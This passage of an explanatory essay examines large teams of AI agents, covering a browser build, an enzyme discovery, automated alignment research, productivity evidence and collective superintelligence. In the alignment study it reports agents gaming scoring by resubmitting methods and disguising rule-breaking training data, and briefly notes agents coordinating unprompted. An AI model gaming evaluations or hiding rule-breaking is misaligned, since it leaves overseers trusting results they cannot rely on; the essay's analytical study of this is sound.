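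This helps explain why the browser disappointed some of the programmers who downloaded it. They found that many versions of the code did not compile, and that the browser relied on existing open-source components for jobs such as reading web pages, although Cursor had presented it as built from scratch. Later versions ran and could display real websites, though with visible faults. Jonas Nelle, another Cursor engineer, told Fortune (2026) that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today", but that earlier models could not have done as well.

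By Lin's figures, the browser also took about a million tokens per line of code, roughly fifty times the compiler's 21,000, unless the two companies count tokens differently. Some of those tokens went to planning and to repairing other agents' mistakes. Later the same month, a programmer who blogs as embedding-shapes directed a single agent for three days and got a simple browser in about 20,000 lines, without outside code libraries. The two browsers don't do the same things, and a person steered the small one throughout, but the comparison suggests that much of FastRender's million lines came from the way the team worked rather than the difficulty of the task.

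Cursor's other large experiment had a clearer goal: replacing the framework its own editor was built on. Agents worked on this for three weeks, adding 266,000 lines of code and deleting 193,000. Like Carlini's agents, which had GCC, they had a working program to copy.

### The enzyme search

The scientific case came closest to Amodei's example of a major discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, with "only high-level direction" from Anthropic's scientists. This was one of the first results from a biology group that Anthropic had formed that spring to see whether general AI models could speed up such discoveries.

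In the preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe how they told AI agents to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new reverse transcriptase systems. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them against viruses, and biotechnologists use them in many laboratory methods.

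*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes an AI agent campaign that ran for 21.5 hours and used 949 sessions and 215.6 million tokens. For each task, one agent planned and did the work and another reviewed it. Agents added new tasks to the list as they went, so the sessions did not all start together. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of genes that might work with them, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

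The discovery came from a digression, when one agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them. Yoon and colleagues argue that ordinary software would have missed the pattern because it looks only for features a programmer specified in advance. A human expert might notice it but can't read that much DNA. On their account, having many agents helped for the reason search theory suggests: most places held nothing interesting, the agents could look in thousands of them independently, and only one had to succeed.

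The system is called ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 copies of a DNA unit about 200 letters long. CRISPR also has an array of repeats, but ART lacks the cutting genes usually found beside a CRISPR array.

By mid-October 2026 nobody had worked out what ART does. The array produces a set of distinct short RNA molecules, and in one virus they made up as much as 8% of the viral RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the virus probably uses them for something. Yoon and colleagues have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those RNAs, and nobody has shown that ART can edit genes. The main reason to hope it can is that the few known systems with similar features can all cut, copy or paste DNA. ART is about where CRISPR was in 1987, a set of repeats with no known purpose. The biologist Lucas Harrington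 complained in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is what it does (*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*, 2026).

#### Who found it first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had already found the system. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) collects his statements to the New York Times. He found the enzymes, which his team nicknamed "jumbotrons", in 2022 in unusually large viruses called jumbo phages. The team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had published nothing. It regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had given Claude unpublished findings. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models.

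Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained the Claude model in question on any user transcripts, and that its biology team has no access to them. It acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so its claim to be first rests on the array and the partner gene.

In October Mestre told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and said he could not prove that it had. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Outsiders can't determine who found the pattern first, because Mestre's work is unpublished and only Anthropic can inspect its training data. If his account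 is right, two groups noticed the pattern separately, which supports the claim that it is real.

There is better evidence on how much people directed the work. According to the preprint, the search ran "without human intervention", and in a later stage the researchers directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. People also did all the laboratory work. Amodei wrote in his announcement that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and described such systems as good at "grunt work" when experts direct them.

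That criticism of the search is too harsh, since no one told the agents to look for repeats. But people chose the enzyme family, which was already known to contain useful systems, and decided which reports to follow up in the laboratory. These decisions require research judgment, which single models have so far shown little of in tests.

Another Anthropic project was even easier to split into independent parts. *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, for 15 targets. In one version of the test, each target had its own session and the sessions ran in parallel. Laboratory tests found working binders for 14 of the 15 targets. The sessions didn't need to share information, and a laboratory could check each design separately.

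### Automated alignment researchers

Research on AI doesn't require a physical lab, and agents can test their ideas without waiting for people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used teams of agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship program.

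For each behavior, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a way to retrain the model, wrote it up as a short paper, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result. Every round began with a fresh session, so each agent left only a memory file for its successor.

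Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model behaves well 40% of the time before training and 70% after, the method has closed half of the gap to 100%. They combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the result on any one of them. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

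Agents shared results on a forum and a leaderboard, where they could read and extend each other's code. To see whether this helped, Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a test on flattery, and the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. The drop was larger when they removed the survey of earlier research, from 29.4% to 20.7%. They ran each version only once, so chance could account for some of the difference. Still, this is one of the few attempts in these projects to measure how much sharing information helps.

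The agents mostly chose similar methods. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on its own corrected answers, and 95% of their methods for reducing power-seeking used another standard technique. Over time their ideas became slightly less varied while their scores kept rising. They improved by refining a familiar approach. Their shared preferences did little harm because that approach was good, but if it had been bad, the five agents would probably have spent two days on it anyway.

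#### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the behaviors. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviors. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

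The comparison favored the agents. They could see their scores and try again, and their result was the best of about 150 attempts, which helps them even if some of the differences between attempts are luck. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores. On three of the seven behaviors, no human idea both improved the model and passed the check on its other abilities, so the agents had almost nothing to beat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct. A fairer one would let people revise their methods over several days, as researchers normally do.

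The difference in cost is easier to interpret. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips used for training. One researcher working for eight hours at the project's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200. For work that a program can score, a team of agents can therefore try a hundred or more ideas for less than it costs to have a researcher try one.

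Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. But people had already chosen the behaviors and built the benchmarks, so they had in effect set the research question.

Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping random variation would raise its score, but some tried to disguise training data that broke the rules. None of these attempts became a reported result. At the same rate, a million attempts would include about 24,000 with cheating, far more than people could examine by hand.

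Cheating is easier to catch when success has a clear measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of alignment research doesn't have one. Even if no agent tries to sabotage the work, convincing results could contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, creating false confidence that a model is safe. Extra copies would not fix this, because the reviewers would miss the same errors as the researchers. Chen and colleagues accept the point and limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks can measure.

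They also had a single agent, running Claude Sonnet 5, improve an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data and brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This is a small example of the feedback loop Amodei describes, in which models help build their successors.

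### The largest teams

The roughly 2,000 agents that worked on Cursor's browser appear to be the largest documented team on one project up to December 2026.

| Project | Agents | Time | Tokens or cost | How the team could check its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | two weeks | about 2.1 billion tokens, $20,000 | test programs and an existing compiler |
| Web browser | about 2,000 at the peak | about a week | trillions of tokens | compiling the code and viewing the pages |
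| Enzyme search | 949 sessions in all | 21.5 hours | 216 million tokens | database searches, then people's laboratory tests |
| Alignment methods | 5 for each behavior, plus 4 to survey the research | up to 48 hours | $4 an hour for each agent | automatic benchmarks |

A team of 2,000 agents is 1/500 of one million, the smallest population that could count as "millions", and 1/25,000 of the 50 million geniuses that Amodei imagined for 2027. Companies run many more than 2,000 copies at any moment, but those copies serve separate customers and share no goal. The largest team produced the least reliable result. In one large test run in 2026, agents began to coordinate without anyone asking them to.

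Every project consisted largely of work that could be split up, such as separate features, stretches of DNA or training methods, and each had some way of catching bad results. In the software projects, people spent months learning how to divide the work and prevent conflicts between agents. Theory and controlled experiments give reason to expect teams to do well on such tasks, so the successes are little evidence of how teams would do on work that can't be divided or checked. Failures are also less likely to be reported. For example, a company would probably not write about 500 agents that spent a month looking for a new theory without finding one.

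The cases also can't separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of using a lot of tokens. Carlini did not have one agent write the compiler with the same budget. That would have been hard, because one agent would have had to work for more than seven months to match sixteen agents working for two weeks, and Anthropic had replaced the model by then. But a test like the one Trammell proposes, with groups of different sizes, would be affordable. If a company gave teams of 4, 16 and 64 agents the same compiler tests and the same number of tokens, the three attempts together would cost about $60,000 at Carlini's prices.

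## Measured effects on research output and the economy

Companies choose which projects to publicise, so a compiler or an enzyme project is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up ordinary research and engineering. Broader measurements cover hundreds of developers, whole companies and the national economy. Their results differ, partly because they measure different things.

### From lines of code to fewer engineers

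In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of the lines of code within three to six months. He told Patel in February 2026 that this had happened at Anthropic and for many of its customers, but he called it a very weak criterion. People thought he meant that companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers, a claim he considers "worlds apart" from his own. Patel made a similar point about compilers, which already write all the instructions that processors run.

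Amodei described a scale that leads from one claim to the other. How much each step raises productivity depends on the share of the job spent writing code. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of her time writing code and the rest on design, testing, setting up machines and writing memos. Suppose also that work she hands to AI takes none of her time.

| Step on Amodei's scale | What the engineer still does | Her speedup in this example |
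|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of the lines | a tenth of the coding and everything else | 1.6 times |
| AI writes all the lines | everything except coding | 1.7 times |
| AI does 90% of whole tasks, including testing and memos | a tenth of the old job | 10 times |
| AI does all of today's tasks | sets goals and manages agents | no limit on the old tasks |
| Companies need 90% fewer engineers | new work, if there is any | depends on how much software people want |

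In practice the gains are smaller, because the engineer has to read what the AI writes. Amodei says that going from 90% to 100% of lines written by AI makes a big difference. This arithmetic doesn't show that, but it might if an engineer who no longer writes code can direct several agents at once. Amodei expects demand for engineers to fall by 90% eventually, but that depends on customers as well as on AI. If each engineer gets ten times as much done and customers want ten times as much software, companies need as many engineers as before.

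Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Managers put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experiments.

### Controlled trials

Randomizing access to AI is the cleanest way to measure a speedup, because it keeps people who like AI, or tasks that suit it, from distorting the comparison. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. For each of 246 tasks, chance decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but afterwards the developers still thought that AI had made them about 20% faster. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the trial's summary.

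METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer said he avoided submitting work that would take him two hours with AI and twenty without it. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimate.

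Developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it helps them, but the developers studied in early 2025 also liked an AI tool that slowed them down.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, the model that wrote Carlini's compiler. People using Fable 5 matched in about 4.4 hours what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times faster. Everyone had AI, so the pilot doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with working without one. The task is also the kind AI does best, because a computer can time the result.

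### Company records

Company records cover much more real work than trials do, but firms adopt AI for their own reasons, so its effect is harder to isolate. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. Under the substitution formula, if coding and everything else have equal weight and only coding grows eightfold, output grows 2.8-fold at σ = 1 and 1.8-fold at σ = 0.5. If half of the new lines are padding, the figures fall to 2 and 1.6.

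The best evidence from outside the AI industry is Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), which uses records of about 300 million events, such as code changes, finished tasks and meetings, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Because firms adopted AI at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare the change at each adopter with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted it. The comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed similarly without AI.

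After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more finished pieces of code for review. The estimated change in the number of software tasks the firms completed was small and statistically insignificant, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton found no sign that the tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden a gain. Code review had become the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and more of the code needed revision.

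The result is an average over whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the agents, and the data end before the strongest models of 2026 appeared. But Anthropic describes the same bottleneck among its own engineers, who use AI about as heavily as anyone. GitHub, where most of the world's programmers store their code, recorded about a billion code changes in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. When Amodei told Patel how much code AI was writing, Patel asked where all the new software was. These findings help answer him. Much of the extra code may be waiting for review, or may do things that nobody needed very much.

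#### Inside Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR staff spend eleven weeks inside the company, where they studied benchmark scores, staff numbers and computing records and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

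According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate of the acceleration is 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks that a computer or a model can grade. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it.

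If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In February Amodei guessed that coding models gave a total speedup of 15 to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. If both figures are right, AI's contribution grew about fourfold in eight months, but one is an executive's guess in an interview and the other depends on benchmark scores.

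Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Anthropic's public report in August put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97 by METR's calculation, and that METR thought the public report understated the acceleration.

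Patel had objected that if AI speeds up AI research, the company with the best coding model should pull ahead, yet the leading companies kept swapping places every few months. Amodei replied that a 5% speedup is too small to notice and that the advantage was only beginning to build up. Competitors were also using Anthropic's models. METR's findings only partly resolve the objection. A doubled pace at one company supports Amodei's account of the speedup, but an increase at every company would leave the race as close as before.

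### Self-reports

People report much larger gains than the trials or the firm records show. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April 2026. It asked separately how much faster they worked and how much more value they produced, because AI also changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour, when she would never have spent the days needed to build it by hand. According to Angels Den's *the 3x is a feeling*, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted replied, and those who did were probably keener on AI than average.

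METR (2026) analysed records of coding sessions by seven of its own staff, rather than relying on their memory, and estimated that the same work would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. The researcher who did the analysis treats these figures as upper limits on the gain in output, because people give AI the work it does fastest and speeding up one part of a job tenfold does not raise total output tenfold.

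In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that it provided little evidence because of its size, its question wording and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

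Reported savings can also fall while models improve. In a yearly survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week dropped from 68% to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Engineering managers reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. Developers might also have begun comparing this year's tools with last year's and forgotten how long the work used to take. A survey can't separate a change in productivity from a change in expectations.

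### Growth, productivity and jobs

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). AI contributes to that figure in two ways. Building a datacenter adds to output as soon as the work is done, even if the chips later stand idle, while using AI adds to output only if people then produce more.

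The building is easy to see. In the government's first estimate, which put growth at 3.4%, investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%, as Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reports. If such equipment makes up 2 to 3% of the economy, this alone added 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points, between a fifth and a third of all growth. That is an upper estimate for two reasons:

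- Statisticians subtract imports, since national output counts only what a country produces itself. A datacenter that costs 10 billion dollars and contains 6 billion dollars of foreign chips adds only 4 billion. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton concludes that AI investment made a big contribution but a more modest one after imports.
- AI projects take workers and materials from other projects. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes almost all growth in investment to AI, and notes that building other than datacenters has shrunk since the start of 2025.

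On the other hand, the equipment figure leaves out the buildings and the spending of households that feel richer because AI companies' shares have risen. Baker thinks this spending drove much of the growth in consumption.

Gains from using AI should appear in productivity, or output per hour of work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that productivity had grown 2.1% from a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years and close to its average since the Second World War. So the acceleration that METR found inside Anthropic does not show up in the national figures.

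It would be surprising if AI's effects on software and research showed up in national output figures. If AI raised the amount of completed software by 12%, the largest effect consistent with Chen and Stratton's data, national output would rise by only 0.24%, because software is about 2% of the economy. The government's November revision of annualized third-quarter growth, from 3.4% to 4.3%, changed its estimate of output by almost as much. A doubling of research speed at a few AI companies, which employ a tiny share of American workers, would be even harder to see.

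Employment has changed little overall. HRD America reported that unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000. Chen and Stratton found no effect of coding agents on total employment at the firms they studied and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI since May 2023. Goldman also estimated that datacenters had created 319,000 more construction jobs than the usual trend. Building AI has therefore probably added more jobs so far than companies say they have cut because of it. Young people may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young* (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

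### Why the gains are slow to spread

Amodei expects the economy to grow 10 to 20% a year once powerful AI exists, and he doesn't think it exists yet. People disagree about why current models do so well on tests but have changed the economy so little, and about how long a country of geniuses would take to change it.

Amodei thinks that models improve quickly and that the economy then adopts them quickly. His evidence is Anthropic's revenue, which grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 or 10 billion in 2025. Large companies lag many months behind start-ups because lawyers and security staff have to approve the tool, executives have to justify the cost, and somebody has to plan the rollout to 3,000 developers. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

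Revenue measures what customers pay rather than what they gain, but companies rarely increase spending tenfold on something useless. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. OpenAI's revenue grew three- or fourfold a year, so Anthropic's tenfold growth partly reflects its success against competitors. Revenue of $10 billion is only 0.02% of the roughly $50 trillion that employers worldwide pay in wages. If it grew tenfold a year, it would pass that total within four years, and Amodei agrees that growth must slow.

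Patel calls diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. He argues that an AI worker should be easier to hire than a person because it can read a company's files and messages in minutes, copies can share knowledge, and an employer that has tested one copy knows what to expect from the next. Companies hire people all the time even though it is slow and risky, so he concludes that if they don't hire AI on the same scale, the AI can't do the job.

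His comparison leaves out an advantage that human workers have. Contracts, courts, insurance and professional licences already exist for them, and companies know what to do when an employee makes a serious mistake. But there is good evidence for his view. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that the organisation sets for its employees. Epoch AI studies these models for a living, so slow legal approval can't explain the result.

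The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the change to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguish inventing a method from building products and getting them adopted. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. On this view, better models do not speed up the change much, because organisations and laws change at their own pace. The firms Chen and Stratton studied, which produced more code than they could review, fit this pattern. The same finding also fits Amodei's account if the firms reorganise quickly, and Patel's if reviewers are slow because the code is poor.

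Following a single model for several years after its release could distinguish the three explanations. If companies keep getting more out of the same model, adoption was the limit, but if output jumps only when a better model appears, the limit was the models' ability. Companies founded around AI are another test because they have no old procedures to change. If they soon outgrow established competitors, Amodei is right that the delays are short. If they produce no more per person than other companies, the models lack something, as Patel believes. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast would gain support if these companies did well but the rest of the economy still took ten years or more to follow, especially in fields such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous.

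### Buying compute before the revenue arrives

Amodei's uncertainty about diffusion makes ordering datacenters financially risky, because a company has to order them one or two years before it uses them. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about 10 billion dollars a year. Ordering a trillion dollars' worth of computing a year, starting at the end of 2027, would have meant assuming that revenue would keep growing tenfold a year.

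| Revenue growth in 2026 and 2027 | Yearly revenue at the end of 2027 | Share of the trillion-dollar bill it covers |
|---|---|---|
| tenfold in both years | 1 trillion dollars | all of it |
| fivefold in both years | 250 billion dollars | a quarter |
| tenfold, but a year late | 100 billion dollars | a tenth |

Amodei said that even 800 billion dollars of revenue would not save Anthropic from bankruptcy if it bought far too many chips. Buying too few would be a much smaller mistake, which would mean turning customers away and having fewer chips for research. Ma compared Anthropic's caution with the plans of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which at that time expected to spend up to 200, 185 and 135 billion dollars respectively in 2026. Unlike Anthropic, those companies have large profits from other businesses to absorb a mistake.

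Patel objected that he would happily pay five trillion dollars for a country of human geniuses, who could start their own companies or do AI research if existing companies were slow to hire them. Amodei answered that spending a trillion a year rather than 300 billion would bring only some extra gain, and that the world could not produce ten trillion dollars' worth of computing starting in mid-2027. He also pointed out that the industry as a whole was building for roughly the dates he gives. By his rough figures, it would add 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, and the amount added would triple each year to about 300 gigawatts in 2029, at a cost of several trillion dollars a year.

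Amodei could be this cautious and still be very confident that powerful AI is coming, but he could not be very confident about the year. If a correct bet would double a company's value and a wrong one would destroy it, the bet is worth making only at better than even odds. Amodei's hunch of one to three years was only about 50/50, and revenue would have to follow almost at once for the bet to pay off. He attributed the risk mainly to slow diffusion, but he said a company could also go bankrupt if the geniuses arrived in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, so he doubts the date of the technology too.

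Patel concluded that Amodei's purchases would suit someone who expects AI to earn trillions in ten years. Amodei rejected this. In the slowest case he finds plausible, the country of geniuses arrives in 2028, when the industry's revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches trillions by 2030. Mowshowitz counted roughly 800 billion dollars of commitments in October 2026, about a sixth of the five trillion Amodei had ruled out. That is still a very large bet for a company that had about 10 billion dollars of yearly revenue at the start of 2026.

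## Superintelligence as a collective: the conceptual arguments

For half a century, writers on superintelligent AI mostly imagined a single machine, whereas Amodei imagines a population of AIs. This changes what would count as superintelligence and how anyone could tell it had arrived.

### The machine that improves itself

The classic version comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He thought it would probably be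 built before the end of the twentieth century.

Good compared his machine with one person, which leaves a gap in the argument. Hundreds or thousands of people work on each generation of AI models, so a machine slightly better than the best of them would add only one excellent engineer. An intelligence explosion requires either a machine that outdoes the whole profession or a great many machines that are each slightly better than its best member. A company that has trained one such machine can fill this gap by running a million copies of it, although the copies still have to work together.

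In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) popularized the name "Singularity" for the moment when machines overtake people. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs faster, from a "strong" kind that thinks in ways we can't. He doubted that a dog's mind, sped up enormously, would produce one human insight even after a thousand years of thinking. He also suggested that a large computer network might, together with its users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity, an early version of the collective idea.

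### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of "a large number of smaller intellects" whose joint performance in many general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", in the wording that EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* quotes.
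- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much more intelligent in kind. Bostrom compares the difference to the one between people and other animals.

The forms of superintelligence suit different problems. Bostrom imagines a simulated brain that runs ten thousand times faster than a real one and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Such a mind would do well on long chains of reasoning but would find the outside world painfully slow. A collective does best on work that splits into parts its members can do in parallel and check separately. Lifeboat Foundation lists firms, academic communities and countries among Bostrom's examples of collectives. A collective improves when it gains members or organizes them better. A quality superintelligence could do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, however many of them try.

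*Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading group's guide to the chapter, explains that Bostrom calls the tasks a system can do itself its "direct reach". The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, but he thinks they have the same "indirect reach" because each could eventually build the others. A large enough collective could invent a better mind, and that mind could copy itself or run faster. His definition also doesn't require a more collectively intelligent society to be wiser, meaning better at getting the important things approximately right, so a million copies that carry out the wrong research program very well would still fit it.

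Amodei's definition of powerful AI combines all three forms, though not always at Bostrom's level:

| Form | In Amodei's definition | Compared with Bostrom's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | each copy works 10 to 100 times faster than a person | far slower than the simulated brain in Bostrom's example |
| Collective | millions of copies that can work together | qualifies only if together they far outdo present-day humanity |
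| Quality | smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields | the top of the human range, but in more fields than any one person masters |

Combining the forms makes it easy to confuse evidence for one with evidence for another. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence about how well a model can think, and the arithmetic for New Carlisle is evidence about how many copies can run, but neither shows that copies can cooperate.

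### A million good professionals

One way to isolate the collective claim is to suppose that each copy works at human speed and is only as able as a good professional, such as a competent chemist or engineer. Would millions of them still be superintelligent?

Millions of expert-level AI copies would be superintelligent compared with one person, but so are many existing organizations. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* remarks that Wal-Mart and South Korea have far more general problem-solving power than any living human. Bostrom's bar is higher, because "any current cognitive system" includes the world's scientists taken together. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018. If the parallelization exponent λ is 0.5, another 5 million professionals would increase the world's effective research effort by only about 25%. Amodei's 50 million would increase it 2.6-fold. A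 tenfold increase, the speedup he predicts for major discoveries in biology, would take nearly 900 million.

The gain is much larger if the copies concentrate on one subject. If 5 million of them joined a field with 100,000 researchers, the same formula would give a sevenfold increase, as long as experiments and equipment didn't run short. Millions of copies with ordinary professional ability could therefore transform a few neglected fields without doing much for science as a whole.

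Copies also have advantages that the formula leaves out. They don't get bored, so they can do work that is too large and dull for people, such as directly reading the raw DNA around thousands of genes. They can divide a job more finely than people would put up with, because no copy minds spending a whole career on one kind of test. And they can share what they know far more easily than people can.

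The copies also lack an advantage of large human populations, variety of talent. If ability follows a bell curve, the most able of 50 million people is about 5.5 standard deviations above the average. Fifty million copies of one good professional include no such person, because every copy has the same underlying ability, even though results vary from session to session. A country of copies therefore has geniuses only if its developer trained a genius-level model.

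#### Problems that may need one better mind

In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move after discussion and advice from several young experts. Kasparov won, but the team played far better than its typical member could have, and he later said he had never put so much effort into a game. A crowd can divide up little of the work in chess, because each position calls for one good move and depends on all the moves before it.

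The case for treating a collective as a superintelligence depends on whether a problem is hard or out of reach. Enough independent attempts will eventually solve a hard problem, but adding copies doesn't help if every copy's chance of success is zero, as it is for Vinge's dogs attempting physics. Good professionals are much better placed, since people like them have done most existing science, but nobody can list in advance the problems that are out of their reach.

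In principle, a group of people could solve any problem that a better mind can, because they could work through its calculations by hand. But a model of GPT-5's estimated size needs about 300 billion operations per token, so a million clerks each doing one operation every ten seconds without a break would take about five weeks to produce one token. The skill would also lie in the clerks' instructions, which someone cleverer would have had to write. The argument therefore doesn't show what groups can do in practice, which is what Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence is about.

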